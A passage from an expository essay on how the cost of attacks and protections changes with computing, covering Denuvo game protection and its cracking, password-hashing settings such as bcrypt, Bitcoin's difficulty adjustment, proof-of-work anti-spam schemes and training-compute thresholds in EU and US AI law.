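The three estimates roughly fit a simple rule, in which the loss halves for every three weeks that the protection lasts:

Loss = 20% × 2^(−w/3)

where w is the number of weeks between release and crack. At 12 weeks, the formula gives a loss of 1.25%. For the imaginary game, the first six weeks of protection are worth about $3 million and the next six about $1 million. If Denuvo costs the publisher much less than $3 million, it can be a good purchase even if someone is certain to crack the game in week seven.

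A game publisher can ignore the falling cost of attacking its copy protection, because the value of the game falls much faster. Over 12 weeks, Moore's law gives an attacker only about 11% more computing per dollar. The designer of a cipher for medical records, by contrast, has to plan for decades of cheaper computing.

Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. After that, they could remove it at almost no cost and perhaps win over customers who refuse to buy protected games.

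His figures are estimates. Publishers rarely release weekly sales, so he inferred them from Steam user reviews and player counts, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes. Press reports disagree about the average loss. Heise gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first 12 weeks, while Slashdot gives an average of 19%. All 86 games used Denuvo, so the study can't show how many sales the protection itself drives away. RSM's *Studie* mentions research at the Rotterdam School of Management which suggested that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it. Some of those low ratings may be protests from people who bought the game anyway, but any sales lost because of Denuvo reduce its benefit to the publisher.

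The general pattern is still believable. Few people buy a game three months after its release, so a crack at that point can prevent few sales. The estimate for the release week depends more on the method and on whether pirates in that period behaved as pirates do today.

### Denuvo's record up to 2026

Denuvo's protection held until a 19-year-old Bulgarian known as Voksi found a way around it, according to Business Insider's *Hackers are playing a cat and mouse game*. In 2017, pirates cracked some Denuvo-protected games within days of release. Sanders's *Denuvo Sues Revolt’s Founder ‘Voksi’ For Game Piracy* reports that the company then improved the product. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) credits Denuvo with seriously delaying pirated copies over the past decade, though it has been a nuisance to many paying customers.

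Denuvo's protection became much weaker in 2026. Pirates had developed a new kind of bypass at the end of 2025, and in the following months they used it to play protected games on the day of release. The bypass required users to turn off some of Windows' security features and trust a hacker's software with deep access to their computers. Many were unwilling, so publishers probably lost less than Volckmann's estimate of 20% of revenue, but nobody has published a figure for the new bypass. Irdeto promised a countermeasure.

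Meanwhile, a cracker known as voices38 was releasing conventional cracks, which don't carry this risk. According to TechSpot, *Doom: The Dark Ages* was the first major 2025 game with Denuvo to be cracked. *Resident Evil Requiem* came out on February 27, 2026, and DSOGaming reported a full crack a month and a half later. By Volckmann's estimates, a crack at that point costs a publisher about 5% of revenue. Ignoring the bypass, the protection had therefore prevented three-quarters of the loss it was meant to prevent.

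The pace of cracking increased over the summer. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that voices38 released five cracks on a single day in September. Each game with Denuvo takes some separate work to crack, which is an advantage over CSS. But a person who has cracked two dozen games has learned a lot that helps with the next one, and each further crack seems to take less work. Some of the cracked games are older, and publishers have little left to lose on those.

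Publishers who buy this kind of protection can't easily tell how many weeks it will last, and past results are their best guide. Anderson writes that it's hard even to guess how much effort it will take to break a disguised program. Theoretical work from 2001 also suggests that no general method of disguising programs can give strong, lasting protection.

### The law behind the lock

Section 1201 is supposed to provide a second barrier when the technical one fails. Anyone who violates the section for profit faces up to five years in prison for a first offense. Like other legal penalties in Surden's account, this one deters people only as far as they expect to be caught.

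VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) describes the complaint that Denuvo filed against voices38 in a federal court in California on September 14. The complaint asks for damages and an order that would also cover future games. Denuvo didn't know the defendant's name and could list only accounts on Discord, Reddit and Steam. The defendant replied on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal" and released more cracks.

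The suit may have frightened other crackers. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reported on September 28 that another cracking group, DenuvOwO, had announced its end after Irdeto went to court to identify voices38. Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, thought this could count in Irdeto's favor but noted that cracks were still coming out. Two months later, according to Sobiraj (2026) in *Denuvo versus voices38*, Denuvo still had not identified voices38, all its requests for information had failed, and it planned to try cryptocurrency services and internet providers next.

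Law enforcement has worked better against people the authorities could find. In 2018 the Bulgarian police took Voksi's computers, and GameRevolution quoted him as saying he could no longer continue. That was a criminal case in Bulgaria, so it provides little evidence about section 1201. Cary, the pay-TV pirate, went to prison in Britain after Sky put a spy in his Dublin sales office and brought its own prosecution.

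Section 1201 has had its clearest effect on companies. 321 Studios sold a popular program for copying DVDs until American courts ruled against it, and it closed in 2004. In 2009 a court stopped RealNetworks from selling a similar product, even though that product kept the copies encrypted. Both companies had addresses and bank accounts in the United States, so the rulings could be enforced against them. Free programs that did the same job remained easy to find, but customers couldn't buy such software in an ordinary shop. Keeping it out of shops probably prevented a good deal of casual copying, although the amount can't be measured.

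The law has also deterred people who weren't pirates. In 2001 a team led by Edward Felten of Princeton withdrew a conference paper about weaknesses in a music protection system after the music industry warned that publishing it could violate the DMCA. The team sued for the right to publish and presented the paper four months later. Security researchers did not get a broad exemption until 2015. Many products now contain software protected by a digital lock, so manufacturers have used section 1201 and similar laws abroad against people who refill printer cartridges or repair broken devices.

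The Library of Congress reviews the exemptions every three years. It has allowed people to bypass locks to repair cars and tractors since 2015, and commercial food equipment in shops since 2024. But the exemptions cover only the act of bypassing a lock, and selling a tool to do it can still be illegal. A farmer may therefore be allowed to bypass a tractor's lock but have no legal way to buy the tool. Surden thought a statute could distinguish between harmful and harmless users, which a cost could not do. Section 1201 began with a broad ban and has made many of those distinctions slowly, through individual exemptions.

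### Keeping part of the product on a server

Much of the entertainment and software industry has since come to rely less on copy protection in the customer's own equipment. Software companies sell subscriptions to programs that run partly on the companies' servers, and many online games work the same way, so a pirate who copies the part on the customer's computer doesn't get the rest. Anderson suggested in 2008 that this might be the ultimate form of copy protection, and by 2020 most of the software industry had adopted it.

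Film companies moved to streaming, which does less to prevent copying because the whole film still has to reach the viewer's screen. Netflix encrypts its streams, but a film still needs to leak only once. Streaming competes with piracy mainly by being convenient and fairly cheap, as Biddle and colleagues had recommended. In exchange, customers have given up some control. They can't keep a subscription program after they stop paying or stay with an old version they prefer, and the streaming company records everything they watch.

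## Costs designed to rise as computers improve

The designers of the DVD could not install a stronger cipher in players already sold. Many password systems have a setting that lets a website's operator increase the computation each guess requires as computers get faster. Bitcoin automatically increases the computation needed to add a block as miners' total computing power grows. A proposal to require email senders to spend computing time on each message could have increased the required time just as easily, but it would have failed anyway.

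### Making each password guess slower

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Anyone who steals the hashes can test guesses the same way on other computers, where the site's limit on failed logins doesn't apply.

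In 1976, crypt, the Unix password hash function, could process fewer than four passwords a second. By 1999, a fast workstation could process more than 200,000. Cipher designers can respond to faster computers by lengthening the key, but people can't memorize a longer password every few years. *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme* (Provos and Mazières, 1999) proposed making each guess require more computation instead.

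The hash function bcrypt fills a set of tables with the digits of π and mixes in the password and a salt, a random value that differs for each user. It then scrambles the tables repeatedly, using the salt and the password in turn. The number of rounds is 2 to the power of the cost setting, so a setting of 10 means 1,024 rounds and 11 means 2,048. Raising the setting by one therefore doubles the work of testing a password, both for the site and for a thief. Finally, bcrypt uses the tables to encrypt a fixed text and stores the result with the salt and the setting.

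The site can raise the setting without making users wait longer because its own computers get faster too. Provos and Mazières reasoned that if people will tolerate a one-second delay, hashing a password should always take close to one second, but no more.

### How often the setting has to rise

If an attacker's computing per dollar grows by a factor g each year, the setting has to rise by log₂(g) steps a year to keep the cost of a guess constant. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49, that is one step every 1.7 years.

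Bcrypt's record is similar. Provos (2023) reports in *Bcrypt at 25* that, at a setting of 5, cracking software could test 62.5 passwords a second in 1999 and 184,000 a second on one RTX 4090 graphics chip in 2022. He warns that such figures may not be directly comparable. Taken at face value, they show a 2,944-fold increase, or 11.5 doublings in 23 years, so the setting should have risen by one step every two years.

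Provos and Mazières reported a default of 6 for ordinary users in 1999, which would have limited an attacker to about 31 guesses a second. The table shows what the same graphics chip could do in 2022 at different settings. The login times come from tests on a 2019 server processor reported in PHP's *Increasing the default BCrypt cost*, except those in the first and last rows, which are extrapolated.

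| Setting | Guesses per second, one RTX 4090 | Time per login |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92,000 | 0.003 seconds |
| 10 | 5,750 | 0.04 seconds |
| 12 | 1,440 | 0.16 seconds |
| 17 | 45 | 5 seconds |

Holding attackers to their 1999 speed would have required a setting between 17 and 18, which would have made each login take five seconds or more. Few people would wait that long. The site's processor had improved much less than the attacker's equipment. If a login in 1999 took as long as a guess, it took 0.13 seconds at a setting of 8, compared with 0.01 seconds on the 2019 processor. That 13-fold improvement allows for fewer than four extra steps, while the improvement in attackers' speed was equivalent to more than eleven. An attacker can test thousands of passwords at once on a graphics chip, but a single login has to go through its rounds one after another.

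Many sites didn't even make the increases that were practical for them. PHP, a programming language for websites, kept its default work factor at 10 for 11 years. Its developers then voted 25 to 0 to raise it in version 8.4, and chose 12 over 11 by a vote of 14 to 12. An increase of one step every two years would have raised it by five or six steps.

Current US guidance, in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, tells sites to set the cost factor as high as practical without hurting performance, increase it as computers improve, and store it with each password. It doesn't specify a number. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that the security group OWASP recommends bcrypt only for older systems that can't use newer functions, with a cost factor of at least 10 and ideally 12 or more.

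### Graphics chips and memory

The newer functions try to reduce the advantage of graphics chips. Provos and Mazières's bcrypt already did this to some extent, because each guess needs its own 4 kilobytes of constantly changing tables, which was awkward for chips with little fast memory. Nvidia has since enlarged that memory so much that 4 kilobytes is tiny compared with it.

"Memory-hard" functions such as scrypt (2009) and Argon2 (2015) let the site increase the memory needed for each guess as well as the number of steps. *Minimum Password Settings* (tobtu, 2022) shows how to choose the amount of memory. A top graphics card of the time could move 960 gigabytes of data a second to and from its memory. Limiting the card to 10,000 guesses a second requires each guess to move at least 96 megabytes. Argon2 in its quickest mode moves its data about twice, so it needs roughly 46 megabytes of memory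 per guess. A faster processor doesn't help the attacker unless the memory is faster too.

The site also needs this memory for every login in progress, which burdens the largest services. Provos thinks this is one reason bcrypt has lasted, although Facebook has used scrypt with 16 megabytes. A memory-hard function with a low memory setting can also be weaker than bcrypt. In 2018 tests listed by Provos, attackers could try 1.4 million passwords a second against scrypt but only 47,200 against bcrypt, probably because the scrypt test used very little memory.

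Companies that sell password security disagree about how much the AI boom has helped attackers. Specops found the RTX 5090 about 65% faster on bcrypt than the RTX 4090 and thinks investment in AI has made such hardware easier to get. Hive Systems (2026) reported that cracking gets 20 to 25% faster every year but denied that AI-grade hardware was the cause. Part of the latest speedup it reported may come from a change in its own assumptions. Hive Systems assumed an attacker with twelve RTX 5090s in 2025 and sixteen in 2026 (*Are Your Passwords in the Green?*, 2026). The four extra chips would by themselves cut the cracking time by a quarter.

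SecurityBrief reported that owners of AI hardware rent out spare capacity for around $5 an hour. If that pays for eight RTX 5090s, a dollar buys about 14 million guesses at a setting of 12. Testing a million common passwords against one account then costs about 7 cents. Finding a random eight-character password of letters and digits would cost about $8 million on average.

So bcrypt protects a good password very well but does little for a common one. Slowing it enough to protect common passwords would make logins unbearably slow, so NIST also requires sites to reject those passwords. It recommends adding a step that uses a secret key stored separately from the hashes. Without the key, a thief can't practically guess the passwords, however much they spend on computing.

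### Bitcoin's automatic adjustment

PHP's developers had to notice that their setting was out of date and vote to change it, whereas Bitcoin's software updates its own setting automatically. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank or company in charge. People called miners compete to add batches of transactions, called blocks, to a shared record, and the winner of each round earns coins. To win, a miner's computer has to try different numbers until the hash of the block falls below a target value. Finding a number that works takes a huge amount of trial and error, but anyone can check it almost instantly.

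The software aims for one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks (20,160 minutes), each participant's computer recalculates the difficulty:

new difficulty = old difficulty × 20,160 / (minutes the last 2,016 blocks took)

The average number of attempts needed to find a block is proportional to the difficulty. If miners double their computing power, the next 2,016 blocks take one week, and the difficulty then doubles. If their computing power halves, the blocks take four weeks, and the difficulty then halves. Bitcoin's rules limit each change to a factor of four. The difficulty started at 1 in 2009 and had passed 100 trillion by late 2024, yet blocks still arrived about every ten minutes.

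This works because the time between blocks shows how much computing power the miners have. A website operator can't observe a thief guessing passwords, so the operator has to estimate the thief's speed from published tests.

Bitcoin's difficulty formula keeps the pace of blocks steady, but it doesn't keep the cost of an attack steady. Someone who wants to rewrite recent transactions needs more computing power than all the honest miners together, so the cost of an attack depends on how much those miners spend. They won't spend more than they earn for long. If the price of Bitcoin halves, some will switch off their machines, the difficulty will fall, and an attack will become cheaper.

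### Charging for email in computing time

Bitcoin's puzzle is similar to one that Adam Back proposed in 1997 as a defense against spam. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had suggested the general idea in 1992. A sender would attach proof of a moderately long computation to each email, and the recipient's computer would reject mail without it. A few seconds of computing would hardly matter to someone writing to a friend, but a spammer wouldn't have time to do this for millions of messages. In Back's scheme, the puzzle included the recipient's address and the date, so a sender couldn't reuse a solution.

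In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes C seconds to solve limits a machine running all day to 86,400/C emails.

One way to set the difficulty of a puzzle that computers must solve for each email is to make it hard enough that spam is unprofitable. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, including electricity and the connection, and a spammer with 100 machines might want another $1 a day from each as income. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, each machine had to send 40,000 emails a day, so a puzzle taking just over two seconds per email would be enough to prevent that. But advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per email and could afford to again.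 About 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale, so at the higher price each sale would cost the advertiser about $33. One seller of fake medicines charged $59.95 for pills that cost $2.50 to make, which would leave about $24 per sale after paying the spammer.

They then considered spammers who use other people's computers. Viruses had already infected about a million machines at a time, and the owners might never notice puzzles running in the background. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to limit each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day.

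| Assumption about spammers | Limit per machine per day | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| They charge 0.005 cents per email | 40,000 emails | 2.2 seconds |
| They charge 0.1 cents per email | 2,000 emails | 43 seconds |
| They control a million hijacked machines | 250 emails | 346 seconds |

The limit of 250 is only about four times what the average computer sends. The limit of 2,000 is 33 times the average, but spammers would buy fast machines while ordinary users kept the ones they had. The best available puzzles, which depended on memory speed, still ran four times faster on the fastest machines than on the slowest. That difference reduces the margin from 33 times to about 8 times.

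Records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider showed that a daily limit of four times the average amount of mail would have affected 1.56% of them, and a limit of eight times the average would have affected 0.62%. Hourly limits were more realistic, however, because many people turned on their computers only shortly before sending mail. The stricter hourly limit would have inconvenienced 13% of customers and the looser one 5%.

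Back objected that senders could be required to solve a puzzle only the first time they wrote to someone. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the numbers but thought it would add many complications. He and Clayton had set out to test the simple scheme, in which every email carries a puzzle. Another later proposal gave harder puzzles to senders with a bad reputation. Either idea might have worked better, but both require the recipient to know something about the sender, and a recipient who knows that much can already filter out much of the spam without a puzzle.

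### When a defender can keep up

The email scheme failed because legitimate senders' computing needs were too close to spammers', not because computing got cheaper. Recipients could have demanded harder puzzles every year, as Bitcoin's software does, but that would have slowed both groups by the same proportion. With passwords, an honest user needs one hash per login, while a thief may need millions or trillions. A site can therefore make each hash slow enough that the thief's search is impractical but the user barely notices the delay. This ratio between honest and hostile use seems to matter more than any other condition.

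The attacker also has to pay again for each attempt. Bcrypt ensures this with salts, which force the attacker to hash each guess again for every user. At 7 cents per account, testing a million common passwords against each of a million accounts would cost about $70,000. The 360 million hashes stolen from MySpace had no salts, so a thief could hash each guess once and compare it with every account. DVD encryption had a similar weakness, because once one person broke it, everyone could use the break. Email puzzles did require new computation for each message, but spammers could solve them on hijacked machines, whose owners would pay for the electricity.

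Someone must also be able to change the setting, and must actually do so. A website's operator can raise bcrypt's cost factor without asking other sites. A universal email scheme would have needed agreement among senders and recipients everywhere. In the 1990s, foreign users of American software couldn't lengthen their 40-bit keys because US law set the limit. Bitcoin's formula removes the risk that people will forget to make the change. PHP kept the same default for 11 years, which suggests that this risk is serious.

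Finally, the defender has to update whatever the old setting still protects. Bcrypt makes this fairly easy because each hash records its setting, so old and new hashes can coexist. WordPress (2025), the publishing software, switched to bcrypt from an older function without asking users to choose new passwords. It rehashes each password the next time the user logs in, when the site briefly has the password itself. Unused accounts keep their old, weaker hashes. Bitcoin's old blocks need no upgrade, because anyone who changes one must also redo the work for every block after it.

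A site cannot upgrade a hash that a thief has already copied, so the copy keeps the setting it had on the day of the theft while the price of guessing falls. If that price falls by a factor of 1.49 a year, the random password that costs $8 million to find today would cost about $150,000 in ten years. Once the user changes the password, the stolen hash is useless for logging in to that site, but it can still help the thief log in to other sites where the user chose the same password.

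## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Compute thresholds need updating, as password settings do. A website's operator knows to raise the password setting as computers get faster, but officials have to decide whether to raise or lower a threshold. If they leave it unchanged, more models cross it every year as developers spend more on training, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed, so equally capable models can fall below it.

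The European Union's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. California sets one of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. All three were written to add duties for developers who exceed them.

### Estimating training compute

For each token of training text, the computer does about six operations per parameter. It needs a multiplication and an addition to make a prediction, and roughly twice as many operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore

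C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

For example, Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate and is almost four times the EU threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, P should include only the parameters used.

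Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At half of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

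The guidelines accept either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ could therefore report 9.3 × 10²⁴ in good faith and stay below the threshold. The largest training runs grow by 30% about every two months, so this margin amounts to only about two months of growth.

Deciding which computing to count is harder than adding it up. Under the guidelines, developers count all computing that directly adjusts the model's weights and all computing used to generate private training data, including data they throw away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that grade the main model's answers.

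Outsiders have much less information. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI usually estimates a language model's training compute from its test scores. For models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Regulators mostly have to trust the developers' own figures. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

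*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that regulators could require estimates by both methods and compare them, ask cloud companies for records, protect whistleblowers, and investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Investigating such models would catch some dishonest developers, but it would also flag honest ones who had found a better algorithm.

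### Why lawmakers chose it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains the appeal of these thresholds. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and researchers have measured this relationship over a wide range of sizes. A developer can estimate the amount of computing before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Cloud companies can check the amount without seeing the developer's code or data. Developers also can't easily evade a threshold by using less computing, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model.

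Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold leaves out small companies and universities. The table shows the cost of renting enough H100 chips to reach each threshold, at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour. The calculation uses half the chips' peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, because the Commission assumes chips run at half their peak speed in one of its examples.

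| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | H100 hours | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for general-purpose models | 10²³ | 56,000 | $130,000 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 5.6 million | $13 million |
| US executive order (revoked) and California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 56 million | $130 million |

If computing per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP will cost about $4 million in three years, which many more companies could afford.

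### The European rules

Article 51 of the AI Act deals with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs to this class unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. It can learn this before training begins, because companies plan large runs in advance. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and cyberattacks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

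A developer can seek an exemption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has to comply while it waits for a decision. The European Commission doesn't accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model. The Commission can also designate a model below the training-compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

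To help decide which models count as general-purpose, the guidelines set a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that can produce text, speech, images or video. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation. The threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a versatile model can qualify even if it was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

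The Commission based the threshold on eight models with around a billion parameters. Because training compute also depends on the amount of training data, a small model can be subject to the rules when a larger one isn't. One of the eight has 600 million parameters and is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another is six times as large, with 3.8 billion parameters, but is below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens.

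Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. The Commission chose a share rather than a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

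This threshold is very high. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the original compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A third of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $17 million of H100 time. Running eight H100s for ten hours, which is enough for a modest fine-tuning job, uses about one ninety-thousandth of that compute. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold and said it was looking ahead to larger ones. The rule spares thousands of small developers paperwork, but it does not cover someone who cheaply removes a model's safeguards.

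### The American rules

Under the executive order of October 2023, companies had to tell the government about models they were training or planned to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the models' weights and what they found when testing the models for dangerous behavior.

The order lasted about 15 months. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, a month after the order ended. Companies may have had to report models still in training, but none seems to have released a model above the threshold while the order was in force.

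California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold. The compute count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Developers whose models exceed the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies with large revenues have further duties, which the next section covers. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

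### More models above the line

Few models exceeded the EU's training-compute threshold when lawmakers agreed on it in December 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts four models above it released by the end of that year and forecasts how many there will be by 2028.

The forecast starts with the total amount of computing for AI, which is projected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. It assumes that 40% of this computing goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. It divides the training share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The forecast repeats the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as how much of each year's training compute the largest model uses.

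| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The number of new models above each threshold also rises each year. At the high end of the forecast, 55 new models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and 105 do in 2028.

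Epoch AI separately forecast the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its median is about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. The two forecasts roughly agree for the end of 2026, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The database omits many lesser-known models, so both forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high.

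Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their predicted ranges. This was an easy test because they had built the model with data from the same years. For the end of 2024, their median estimate was 23 models above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI had counted 24. By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted 30 above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶.

A later count of models up to mid-2025 found 33 above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. The true number was probably between 33 and 55, a range that covers most of the forecast for the end of 2025. As companies publish less about how they train their models, it may become impossible to check these forecasts from public information.

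Some of these models are available only in China and so fall outside the EU rules, and those that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, the list already includes models that were far from the frontier by 2025, such as Inflection-2, a 2023 model trained with almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok-3 used about 46 times as much. Regulators who have to examine both will have less time for Grok-3.

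### Capabilities that fall below it

A fixed line also covers less and less of what once worried its drafters. Estimates of how quickly algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability range from a factor of about 3 a year to about 60. If the factor is A, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take less than 10²⁵ after

t = ln(C/10²⁵) / ln(A)

years. The table applies this to two models, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, and to a model at exactly 10²⁶ FLOP.

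| Model | Original FLOP | Falls below 10²⁵ at 3 times a year | At 16 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Model at the US threshold | 10²⁶ | 2.1 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 years | 1.4 years | 11 months |

The original models stay above the threshold because their training compute doesn't change, but the threshold wouldn't cover new models that do the same things with less compute. At the slowest rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP before the end of 2023, around the time lawmakers settled on that figure. The faster rates are less reliable over several years, but they describe developers catching up with existing models, which is how new models would reach the same capabilities below the threshold.

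Whether this is a failure depends on what the threshold is for. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission says this isn't a fixed level. So a model that would have been among the best in 2024 may not qualify in 2027, even if it can do everything that made the 2024 models seem risky. This makes sense if the danger comes from surprises at the frontier. But a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, is just as dangerous when ten companies have it, and the supercomputer limits had the same problem.

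The Commission's power to designate a model doesn't fully solve this, because it also depends on the model having capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A widely used model might still qualify through its impact.

### Distillation and inference

Distillation and inference also let developers move computing to places where the count leaves it out.

When a developer distills a stronger model into a new one, the EU guidelines don't count the computing used to train the stronger model toward the new model's total. Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of text and then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on it. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Training the small model takes another 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The total is less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold, although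 training Llama 3.1 405B itself took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If someone else had already published the text, the company would count only the 4.8 × 10²² FLOP and fall below even the 10²³ guideline. The Commission leaves out public text because a developer often can't tell whether a model wrote it. Counting the stronger model's training could also lead to the strange result that a model small enough to run on a phone is presumed to pose systemic risk. The small model won't match the stronger one at everything, but it may come close in the subjects the text covers.

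Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU Act, the old US order and the UK's voluntary approach did not address this use of inference. He gave the hypothetical example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10²⁴ when it has more time to reason. The method works best on problems where a right answer is easy to recognize.

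Using less training this way means that each answer takes more computing. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion parameters and writes a million tokens of reasoning for each answer. Each answer then takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training compute saved would be enough for roughly 500 million answers. A company that expects to generate more answers than that might as well train the larger model. But someone who wants only a few hundred answers to dangerous questions keeps nearly all of the saving and stays far below the threshold.

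Models of this general kind already exist. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, although their larger versions probably exceeded that.

### Is a rough filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted. As Ansari summarizes her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. A model's abilities also depend on how people use it after training. A threshold that looks sensible when lawmakers write it may soon be obsolete.

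Heim and Koessler agreed that training compute was a crude guide to capability and an even cruder guide to risk. But they thought Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds were for. In their view, a threshold should be a first filter that picks out models for regulators and developers to test before deciding what precautions they need. Other measures, such as tests of dangerous capabilities or the number of users, are better, but nobody can use them before a model has been built.

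They also expected algorithms to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. And they pointed out that most AI rules shouldn't depend on training compute at all. A company that uses a small model to screen job applicants, for instance, can be subject to hiring rules regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

Using the threshold as a first filter works well when the problem is that too many models cross it. The developer of a harmless model loses some time and money, but a closer review can then exempt the model. The EU allows for this by letting developers contest the classification. The filter works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach that review. Someone has to find them another way, and the less computing a model needs, the more developers there are to watch.

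Part of the reply is also out of date. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, because fine-tuning used little computing and researchers had no good measurements of how it affected ability. They noted, however, that improvements after the main run could raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵. A year later, after reasoning models arrived, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the link between the main training run and capability had weakened. They still considered training compute the best measure available before a model's release, and recommended counting all the computing that adjusts a model's weights.

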